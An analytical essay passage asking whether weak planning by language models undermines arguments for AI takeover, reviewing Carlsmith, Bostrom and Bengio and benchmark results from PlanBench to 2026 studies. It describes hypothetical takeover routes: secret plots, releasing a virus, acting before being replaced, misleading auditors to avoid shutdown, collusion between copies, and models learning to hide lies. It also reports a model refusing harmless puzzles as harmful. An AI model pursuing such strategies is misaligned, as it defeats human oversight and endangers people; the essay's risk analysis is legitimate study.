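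How far the probability of premise A should fall depends on what one thinks the weakness in planning shows. Someone who believed in 2024 that language models would need another ten years to learn to plan would have little reason to lower it, because the deadline is 2070. Someone who believes, as LeCun does, that language models will never plan but another kind of AI will also has little reason to lower it, since an APS system doesn't have to be a language model. Only a person who expects *every* approach to fail for decades has grounds to put the probability close to zero. Carlsmith says that going below 10% would seem to him "weirdly confident".

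A delay could still reduce the risk by giving researchers more time to learn how to build planners that don't seek power, which would make premise C less likely. Carlsmith remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress on this.

Some results from today's language models could count against the forecast that future systems will be dangerous. Sceptics may object that the forecast can't be tested, because its defenders can always say that the dangerous systems haven't arrived, but the trend in planning ability would be a test, and much better evidence than a single low score. If models had improved for years at mathematics, programming and conversation but not at planning, that would suggest that planning needs something their developers don't know how to supply. A steady rise in planning alongside those skills would be evidence against that.

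### One long plan or many short ones

Premise 1 also leaves open how much planning a takeover needs. Bostrom's scenario requires a lot, because one system has to prepare in secret for a long time while people who would stop it look for signs of trouble.

A simple calculation shows why the need for secrecy makes a takeover so hard. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, and a single failure exposes the plot. The chance of success is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Now suppose the system can repeat any failed step once without anyone noticing. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the whole plan succeeds about 78% of the time, even though the system is no better at any single attempt. Real plots don't divide neatly into independent steps, but the example suggests that the skill a takeover requires depends heavily on how many mistakes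 the system can make without being caught.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to think it might not be very forgiving. Governments, companies, banks and operators of computing clusters are likely to be watching for misbehaviour, possibly with the help of AI systems. Scientific research and manufacturing can require large facilities that are hard to hide. Anyone who expects a single secret plan to succeed has to show that an AI could keep its preparations hidden in these conditions, or could win in so few steps that secrecy wouldn't matter much.

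Bengio and colleagues make an argument of the latter kind. An AI might secretly prepare a lethal, highly contagious virus and release it. Even with help from friendly AI systems, people would need months or years to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and the AI could release more viruses in the meantime. This would take much less manoeuvring than gradually taking over the world's institutions. But the AI would still have to get the virus made, and to end up in control it would have to keep its computers running after the people who maintained them had died.

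They also point out that a system might act on a plan it doesn't trust. If it expected its developers to replace it with a new version, trying a plan with a small chance of success could serve its goals better than waiting. Poor planners might therefore attempt takeovers, though most attempts should fail.

AI systems could also gain power without one long plan, through small gains made by many systems. One AI might rent extra computing power to help finish a task, another might mislead an auditor who could have shut it down, and a third might lobby against a rule that would restrict it. Each action would benefit the system within days or weeks, and no system would need to have the final outcome in mind. Grace lists gradual accumulation of power and resources as one way superhuman AI could come to control the future. Carlsmith also does not assume that a single system ends up in charge. He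 observes that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no one human rules the world.

The chimpanzee comparison supports only part of this view. Humans didn't need a grand plan to overpower chimpanzees, but the people who cleared forests and built farms could plan a harvest. The comparison suggests that a takeover could emerge from ordinary, medium-term planning by many agents, but it gives no reason to think that agents that cannot plan could bring one about.

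Defenders of the gradual route also have to show that the small gains would add up. AI systems with different objectives would compete with each other as well as with people, and some of their gains would cancel out. Bengio and colleagues think AI systems might collude when this served their goals, and that copies of the same system might do so especially readily because they would share the same goals. Even then, people would have many chances to step in. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass new laws. Carlsmith gives premise E a probability of only 40%, even assuming AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, partly because he thinks the world might then respond effectively.

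Carlsmith expects systems that plan less strategically to misbehave more often in situations where someone will catch them, which would warn people while the problem was still manageable. But he doubts that warnings would be enough. Developers who punish a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies they can detect. Some may know about the danger and carry on anyway because their competitors are doing the same. For the small gains to end in a takeover, failures like these would have to persist through repeated incidents until people could no longer reverse those gains.

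If that is a realistic possibility, the planning that matters for premise 1 is much more modest than Bostrom's scenario suggests. It may be little more than an AI would need to manage a factory or run a political campaign. Carlsmith expects people to want AI for long-term work like this, and expects competition to push them to automate more and more of it.

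## Language model scores on planning benchmarks, 2022 to 2026

The sceptical argument's second premise, that language models do badly on planning benchmarks, was true when people first cited it. In 2023 the best model solved about a third of a set of small Blocksworld problems, and almost none of them when researchers replaced the names. A model released in September 2024 solved nearly all the small problems with the original names, but only about half with the names replaced, and few of the larger problems. By 2026 the strongest model solved about as many large problems as the best classical planners, even without meaningful names, though both still failed on about a third.

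### How PlanBench works

Most of the early evidence comes from PlanBench, which Kambhampati's group developed in 2022. Its best-known part is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and a shortest solution of 2 to 16 steps. The Sussman anomaly, which has three blocks and a six-step solution, would be one of the easier ones.

A program turns each problem from PDDL into English by filling in sentence templates. The prompt lists the four actions and their rules, describes the starting arrangement and states the goal. "One-shot" prompts also include a solved example, which "zero-shot" prompts omit. A second program translates the model's answer back into PDDL, and the verifier VAL checks it. Valmeekam and colleagues mark an answer wrong if the second program can't find a plan in it, but otherwise accept any valid plan. In one of their examples, GPT-4's plan was marked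 correct even though it moved a block to the table unnecessarily and took six steps when four would have been enough.

PlanBench also covers package deliveries (the Logistics domain) and asks several kinds of question besides "find a plan". GPT-4's Blocksworld scores on some of them were:

| What the model had to do | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Find a valid plan | 34.3% |
| Find a plan with the lowest cost | 33% |
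| Work out the state after a given sequence of valid actions | 31.8% |
| Find a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% |
| Judge whether a plan is valid and, if not, name a fault | 58.6% |
| Reuse part of an earlier plan | 65.3% |

Working out the resulting state requires no search, only applying the rules for each action in turn, yet GPT-4 usually got the answer wrong. This matters because a system that cannot reliably track the state of the blocks will plan badly even if it searches well.

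GPT-4 did somewhat better when it had to change a plan. In that test, a program carries out part of a valid plan and moves the block in the hand to the top of a random stack, and GPT-4 must write a new plan from there. It may have scored higher only because the prompt already showed a valid plan for the original problem.

### GPT-4 and fifty people

GPT-4 scored much higher than its predecessors. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested five OpenAI models on 600 planning problems. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 6, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206. Without the example, GPT-4 solved 210, or 35%.

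The group tried several ways to improve the results. Asking GPT-4 to write out the state at each step raised its total only to 214, and giving it the problems in PDDL instead of English cut the total to 106. GPT-3 improved a good deal after further training through OpenAI's system on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems and their solutions, solving 122 of the 600, but it was still well short of GPT-4.

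Some of GPT-4's mistakes were more than small slips. The researchers regraded its plans under much more lenient rules, in which any action could run at any time and no action made a fact false. A plan whose only error was failing to clear a block first would pass under these rules, but about 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed to reach the goal.

Changing the names lowered scores far more. In Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces terms with misleading words such as *feast* for "unstack", GPT-4 solved one of 600 problems without an example. When the researchers used random strings instead, it solved none. With a solved example, it solved 26 problems with misleading words and 12 with random strings. With an example that included the written-out states, it solved 54 of the problems with misleading words. The researchers concluded that the model was matching patterns, because changing names should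 not affect reasoning.

For comparison, the group gave each of 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem, chosen at random from the same 600, with the same rules and a solved example. Thirty-nine of them (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although participants weren't asked for the shortest plan. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, but even 65% is far above GPT-4's rate.

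The study didn't include a human test of the disguised problems, so we don't know how much of GPT-4's sharp drop in score was specific to machines. People would probably slow down and make more mistakes if they had to *feast* one object from another, but it is hard to believe that they would fail 599 times out of 600.

### The 2024 models and o1

Over the next year most progress was on the ordinary problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report these zero-shot results on the two sets of 600:

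| Model | Developer | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 23.8% | Refused to answer |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 54.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 59.3% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | Meta | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 97.8% | 52.8% |

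Only the last two are reasoning models. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded that answering the Mystery problems would be harmful, presumably because they repeatedly mention attacks and pain.

A dictionary matching the disguised words to ordinary ones didn't help the older models much. When the group gave GPT-4 this dictionary, it solved 10% of the Mystery problems, compared with 35% of the problems in ordinary words. Language models are good at translation, so GPT-4 should have been able to close that gap by translating the problems before planning. It seems to have had both skills but couldn't combine them reliably.

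The group tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, within about a week of its release. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, a higher rate than the 50 people achieved, and 52.8% of the Mystery version, more than five times the 10% that GPT-4 solved with the dictionary. Because the 600 problems had been public since 2022 and might have been in the model's training data, the researchers also made a new set of disguised problems with random strings for names. O1-preview solved 37.3% of these without a solved example, whereas earlier models had solved none.

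Part of the drop from 52.8% might be due to the change in format, because the Mystery problems were in English and the fresh ones were in PDDL. But a longer follow-up by Valmeekam and colleagues found the same pattern in a second domain, Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems and 52% of their disguised versions. The smaller o1-mini solved only 3.5% of the Blocksworld problems with random strings, so training a model to reason didn't by itself make it robust.

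O1-preview also did poorly on larger problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI was limiting how much the preview version could reason about each problem, which may have lowered its scores.

O1-preview was even less reliable when no plan existed. The test used 100 small problems, each made impossible by an extra demand in its goal, such as requiring a block to be in two places at once. O1-preview recognised 27 of them as unsolvable. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. When random strings replaced the names, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable ones impossible. This weakness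 could matter outside puzzles, since a planner that doesn't notice when a goal is impossible will waste effort on it.

Testing o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds per ordinary problem. Fast Downward solved every ordinary problem in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. This is a good reason to use Fast Downward for stacking blocks, but it has little bearing on whether a model can plan. A cost of 42 cents per plan would also be unlikely to deter a system that was trying to seize power.

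Kambhampati's group called the result a "quantum improvement", though still far from a perfect score. They had long argued that language models do something like approximate retrieval, and they now suggested that o1 did approximate reasoning. If they were right, GPT-4's results were already a poor guide to models trained like o1, and anyone relying on premise 2 after September 2024 needed newer evidence.

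### 360 new tasks

In a study first published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planning software, and generated 45 new tasks in each. The tasks were much harder than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL files for a task, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. The researchers then repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names.

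The study compared the models with three strong classical planners: LAMA, a common baseline in earlier studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners from the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu solved 234 of the 360 tasks, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. Obfuscation does not affect these planners, so each has only one score.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | The job | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
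|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Direct robots painting a pattern on a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers collecting samples and images | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
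| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total (360)** | | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner when the tasks used ordinary names and three fewer when they did not. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 233 tasks with ordinary names and 203 without them. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model from a Chinese developer, solved 157 and 93.

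OpenAI's models improved abruptly. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary tasks and no obfuscated ones, and GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary tasks and 152 obfuscated ones. The study used versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from April and August 2025. A straight line through the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 would have predicted little of GPT-5's improvement. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did better because OpenAI trained it specifically for problems that require reasoning.

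GPT-4.1's results also show how much an assessment of a model's planning ability can depend on problem size. The model solved only 3 of the 45 ordinary Blocksworld tasks here. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it solved 92% of a different set of 300 Blocksworld puzzles, but only 18% when the puzzles were disguised. The reasoning models in that study did better than the standard ones on both versions. One of them, QwQ-32B, did very well even on the disguised puzzles, but usually needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per solution.

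Several plans in the study by Corrêa and colleagues run to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the lift domain. A plan that long may be less difficult than its length suggests, because a lift can serve its passengers one at a time, repeating about four actions for each (go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination, let them out). Even so, GPT-5 had to keep track of where each passenger was throughout, and two years earlier GPT-4 had usually failed to keep track of a handful of blocks.

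Gemini's lead over the planners probably doesn't mean much, and it is fairer to call them about level. Childsnack alone accounts for 21 tasks in Gemini's favour, and without that domain Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 211 to 201. Taking the best of the three planners' scores in each domain would give a total of 253. Chance also affects the results when a model has only one attempt. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random strings, and there is no obvious reason why losing the names would have helped it.

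The early results were persuasive because language models failed on toy problems, all of which planning programs solved instantly. The best model now does about as well as the programs on tasks hard enough that the programs fail a third of the time. This is enough to make premise 2 false as it stands.

### What the 360 tasks leave open

The total scores obscure weaknesses in some domains. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks. Sokoban is also hard for classical planners, the best of which solved 22. Rovers is clearer evidence of a weakness specific to the models, because LAMA solved 34 of the 45 tasks and no model solved more than 16. Whether gaps like this will last bears on premise 3.

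The obfuscation itself may have failed for some domains. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, which Google makes visible to users, and found that the model often identified a disguised domain from its structure alone. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. For the four it recognised, it could have drawn on strategies from its training data.

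Without the names, Gemini's total fell by seven tasks in the four domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and by seven in the four it didn't, from 141 to 134. If recognition explained the good scores, Gemini should have lost few tasks in the first group and many in the second. A model that recognises a domain still has to solve each new task, just as someone who knows that a puzzle is a sudoku still has to solve it. Names still help, especially the weaker models. Without them, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved two-fifths fewer.

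Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more reasoning when the names in a task were obfuscated, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

The models still can't guarantee that a plan is valid. When a classical planner fails, it normally runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, but a model can return a plan that looks valid and contains an impossible step. Corrêa and colleagues discarded every plan that VAL rejected, but VAL needs an exact description of the task. Without one, a user of Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had no sure way to tell the 245 valid plans from the rest.

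The study also did not require the shortest plans or include tasks with no solution. Gemini often solved Blocksworld tasks inefficiently by first putting every block on the table, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when a plan must be as short as possible. This matters less for the sceptical argument than for industrial planning, because someone seizing power would need plans that work but would seldom need the shortest ones.

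The language models use orders of magnitude more energy per task than the classical planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. That difference should matter to a company scheduling lorries, but it matters much less as evidence of what the models can do. Their owners already pay to run them on far more trivial tasks.

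Language models do badly on *some* planning benchmarks, but so does every classical planner in the study. This weaker premise would give a sceptic only weak support for the claim that no language model could plan a takeover.

### Scores for newer models

Results since then are patchy, and some look contradictory. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies models writing PDDL for a classical planner, but it also tests the models planning unaided for comparison. In the unaided tests, Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 97% on Mystery Blocksworld and 97.5% on disguised Logistics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33.3% and 7.3% on the same tasks.

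On the same four PlanBench tests, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. A likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 did little or no reasoning before it answered, so its low score is not good evidence that OpenAI's newer models can't plan. Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, and the choice can greatly change its score. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which tests models on mazes presented as pictures, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes with reasoning off and 92 with reasoning set to low. Finding a path through a picture is a different skill from classical planning, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about 30% even with reasoning. But the gap between GPT-5.5's two results suggests how GPT-5.4 might have scored so far below GPT-5-mini.

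La Malfa and colleagues' marking is also less trustworthy than VAL's. They used 50 problems per test in each of three runs, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each answer corresponded to a reference plan. When GPT-5-mini marked GPT-5.4's Mystery Blocksworld answers repeatedly, the score varied by six percentage points. It might also reject a valid plan for differing from the reference. Neither problem could plausibly explain the gap between 97% and 33%, but both are reasons not to read much into small differences.

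*PetriBench* (2026), a related kind of test, tests models with questions about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place according to fixed rules, much as blocks do in Blocksworld. Two mid-2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, lost accuracy as the problems got harder. This fits the pattern since o1-preview, in which newer models cope with larger problems but still fail on large enough ones.

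A recent paper may test older models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results that would suit the sceptical argument well, but they come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. The researchers left out reasoning models because they wanted to know whether certain prompting methods and agent designs improve planning, and developers had designed those methods for models that don't reason at length by themselves. The results therefore can't support premise 2 for the systems of 2026.

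The study still provides useful evidence about agents. It has 50 tasks in five domains, ten of them impossible. In one version the model writes a complete plan, and in the other it acts step by step through tools and can check the current state at any time. The best score on the solvable tasks fell from 77.5% with complete plans to 40% with step-by-step action, even though an agent could always write a full plan first and then carry it out. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and most of their failures came from attempting something impossible.

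However, a single impossible action ended the attempt, so an agent that tried to pick up a covered block could not read the error message and then uncover the block. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose this rule to represent settings where a wrong action would be dangerous, and they acknowledge that reporting the error and letting the attempt continue would favour the agents.

The models recognised that the impossible tasks had no solution in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. They wrongly gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 attempts. For a reasoning model, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues still cite o1-preview's 27%, from 2024. Scores for finding plans have changed greatly since then, but they don't measure whether newer models have also become better at recognising when no plan exists.

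## Whether the remaining failures are a lasting limit

Language models still fail on large enough planning problems, and Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that later systems will not overcome this weakness. A list of current failures can't establish that premise, because a similar list from 2023 would have included small Blocksworld problems that models now solve routinely. The sceptic needs either a reason to expect the failures to last or evidence that successive models keep failing in the same way.

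### Planning as retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, gives a reason to think the failures may last, based on how language models work. He calls them "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it, based on how often each word has followed them in a body of text. Unlike a database, which returns the exact record requested, a language model rebuilds an answer word by word and may mix pieces of many texts. Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval". On his account, a model that solves a Blocksworld problem has put together something resembling the solutions in its training data, without working out which actions are possible.

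He compares the problem of testing for this with an old interview question, why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions. His group posed a fresh question by renaming the actions in a planning problem, and GPT-4 failed it almost completely.

In the essay, Kambhampati accepts that more training on planning problems might improve a model's guesses, but says this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. He also doubts that models can fix bad guesses by criticising them. In two studies from his lab, performance got worse when a model checked its own answers, because it approved wrong ones and rejected right ones.

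The first claim makes the retrieval account useless for assessing premise 3. If every improvement from training counts as better retrieval, no score could refute the account by showing that a model plans, but the account also no longer predicts low scores. Premise 3 is about whether later systems will produce working plans, and a hostile AI's working plan would still be dangerous if the AI had retrieved it.

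The retrieval account predicts that models should do much worse when the wording is unfamiliar. GPT-4 did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse when random strings replaced the names, even on much harder problems. Gemini may well be retrieving more abstract patterns than GPT-4 did, but having patterns that still work when every name is replaced is a large part of what people mean by knowing how to plan.

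A better argument for a lasting limit is that a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it writes, while a hard planning problem can require a very long search. A model that must answer at once therefore can't search much. But reasoning models, which came after Kambhampati's essay, can do more computation on a problem by writing more words before they answer.

### Errors that compound

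Yann LeCun's best-known argument also starts from the fact that language models write one token at a time. He presented it in a talk at New York University in March 2023. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 15,000 tokens has a chance of about three in ten million. Better training can reduce *e*, but the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

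The formula assumes that each token carries the same risk of error whatever came before it, so that errors are independent. It also assumes that no error can be recovered from. Reasoning models give more reason to doubt this second assumption, which is part of the definition of *e*, than the first. A reasoning model that begins the three-block problem with the wrong move can detect the mistake and start again, so its final plan may still be right.

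Allowing for recovery changes the mathematics completely. Suppose that at each step a model goes off track with probability *e* and, when off track, gets back on with probability *r*. Over a long run, the chance of being on track settles at

*r* / (*e* + *r*).

If *e* is 1% and *r* is 10%, that is about 91%, no matter how long the run is. Without recovery, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps would be about 0.004%.

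Results from reasoning models are hard to reconcile with the version of the argument in which models cannot recover from errors. QwQ-32B usually needed at least 15,000 tokens for each of the disguised Blocksworld puzzles it handled so well. Under LeCun's formula, a model would need an error rate per token, *e*, of about one in 67,000 to succeed even 80% of the time at that length. Either the error rate is that low or the model recovers from many of its errors, and both possibilities weaken the argument.

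I wouldn't discard LeCun's argument entirely, though, because a model has to notice an error to recover from it. The self-criticism results from Kambhampati's lab suggest that earlier models often couldn't. An agent acting in the world can also make errors it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. LeCun's formula applies when errors go unnoticed or can't be undone, and we need experiments to measure how often that happens.

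### The University of Bath study

A third reason comes from research on "emergent abilities", which larger models seem to acquire without being trained for them and small models lack. If planning could emerge this way, a developer might build a dangerous planner by accident. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether abilities do emerge this way in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024).

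The researchers wanted to know what larger models could do without in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, they tested 18 models from the GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA families on 22 tasks. The models ranged from 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. The researchers compared prompts with and without examples, and basic models with versions trained to follow instructions.

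Without instruction training or examples in the prompt, nearly all the supposed emergent abilities disappeared. Memory or a grasp of grammar could explain the few that remained. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction training helps a model apply in-context learning when the prompt contains only an instruction, rather than giving it new reasoning abilities.

The university announced the results in August 2024 under the headline that AI poses no existential threat to humanity. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author, said the fear that a model would do something unexpected, innovative and dangerous was not valid. Iryna Gurevych, another co-author, was more careful. She said the evidence didn't support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking skills behind particular threats, but that this did not mean AI was no threat at all.

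OpenAI released o1-preview the following month, too late for the study to include it. More importantly, o1's planning was not emergent in this sense, because developers deliberately trained reasoning models to solve multi-step problems. We can infer little about whether developers can produce an ability on purpose from evidence that it doesn't appear by itself. If Lu and colleagues are right, dangerous planning is less likely to arrive as a surprise, which is a useful finding but a much weaker claim than the headline's.

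Whether an ability comes from in-context learning also matters less than it might seem. A model that needs instructions and an example in its prompt to plan can still plan, since anyone can supply them.

### A box in a corridor

These arguments predate most reasoning models, but some studies from 2026 report failures in newer systems. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, a goal at the other and a box in between. The player only has to push the box to the goal, so the correct answer is a single direction repeated the right number of times.

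The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares in steps of 5, with each length in four orientations, which gave 80 maps. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's openly released GPT-oss 120B eight attempts at each map, with one solved example and no tools. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and the models failed almost completely on the longest corridors.

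Monti and colleagues think the main cause was miscounting. The models received each map as rows of typed characters, so they had to count identical symbols in a line and track their position in it. If a model has probability *p* of losing count at each square, its chance of success over ℓ squares is about (1 − *p*)^ℓ, which has the same form as LeCun's formula. If *p* is 3%, the chance of success is about 47% over 25 squares and 5% over 100. The measured curves were less regular. GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at around 50 squares, perhaps because it had memorised something similar, and in some attempts a model repeated one move or line of reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

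The researchers then had GPT-5-mini describe each map in PDDL and gave the description to a classical planner to solve. They also tried other models, including DeepSeek-R1, but those couldn't use the tools properly. The planner helped GPT-5-mini only modestly. In 320 attempts, the model made only seven PDDL syntax errors. Much more often, it wrote a valid description of a different corridor, so the planner solved the wrong puzzle. A program that counted characters might have helped more than the planner.

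This makes the paper's suggestion of "inherent architectural limitations" hard to accept as a claim about planning. A model that miscounts the squares would fail even if it correctly planned to push the box forward. Monti and colleagues treat the test as a sanity check and warn that success or failure on it may not transfer to richer problems. The result still counts slightly against the models, because a system that loses track of a straight corridor could also lose track of more consequential things.

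### Short-sighted first steps

The errors reported in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) look much more like bad planning. The models had to answer questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things. For example, to find where a novel's author was born, a model has to go from the novel to its author and then to the author's birthplace. A link from the novel to its country of publication leads away from the answer, though it may look promising because the question asks for a place.

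The researchers called tempting links of this kind "myopic traps". They made sure every question had a findable answer and gave the models full access to the relevant part of the graph, so missing information couldn't explain the failures. They then compared four ways of choosing a link.

| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
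| Take the link that looks best now | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Keep several partial paths that look best so far | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Look two steps ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE, the researchers' own method | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE simulates several possible paths, scores each path as a whole, and uses the scores to revise its estimate of how good the first step is. It takes only that step and then plans again from the new position. The differences in performance between methods disappeared when the researchers forced every method to start with a correct step, and every method failed when the forced first step was a trap.

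They also prove that choosing by immediate appeal can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a system scores action *a* above action *b*. One can construct an environment where *a* leads to a reward of zero and *b* leads, one step later, to a reward of *M*. The system takes *a* and misses the larger reward, however large *M* is. Looking one step ahead would avoid this particular mistake.

But a trap can lie beyond any fixed distance. For a task of *H* steps and a planner that looks *k* steps ahead, Wang and colleagues construct environments in which the loss is at least

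*R*max × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋,

where *R*max is the largest reward available in one step and the brackets mean rounding down. With 101 steps and a lookahead of four, the planner loses at least 20 times the largest single reward. Human planners also have limited foresight, so this can't be a reason to think that a system is incapable of planning. How often the world contains such traps is a separate question.

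The paper's title uses "reasoning" to mean choosing each action by how good it looks at the time. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of LLaMA 3.1, none of which is a reasoning model in the sense used for o1. A reasoning model can write out where several actions would lead before it picks one, and the researchers didn't test whether that prevents the early errors.

The results also suggest that the weakness was partly in how the researchers used the models. On one set of harder questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 58.2% to 73.6% when the same model used FLARE instead of working one step at a time. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for an agent without that training that used FLARE. If training can provide most of the benefit of explicit lookahead,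 short-sightedness is unlikely to be a permanent limit.

### Longer tasks for agents

The largest of these studies, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), introduces HORIZON, a set of tests that lengthen short tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

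Success fell in all four settings as the tasks grew, and it usually fell abruptly. The robot tasks gave the starkest figures.

| Length of robot task | GPT-5 family | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

This is much worse than independent errors would produce. If GPT-5-mini failed each subtask independently at the rate for the shortest tasks, its success rate would fall to 7.4% only after about 34 subtasks, far more than these tasks contained. So LeCun's independence assumption can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. One mistake may make the next more likely, or a longer task may contain a difficulty that none of its parts has.

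The numbers come from a small sample. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/27, which fits nine tasks in each of three runs, and some results varied a lot between runs. The robot test also gave the models no chance to correct mistakes, because they had to write the whole plan, including the positions and angles of the grippers, before the simulation carried it out. The test therefore partly measured whether a model can calculate where to put a robot's hand, which is not quite the same as whether it can work out what to do next.

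Wang and colleagues used another language model to classify the failures, after checking its labels against a person's on 40 runs. Forgetting and errors in dividing a task into parts were both common. In one web task, an agent set a filter for new goods but, after a long series of pages, put a refurbished item in the basket, even though the instruction to buy a new one was still in its input.

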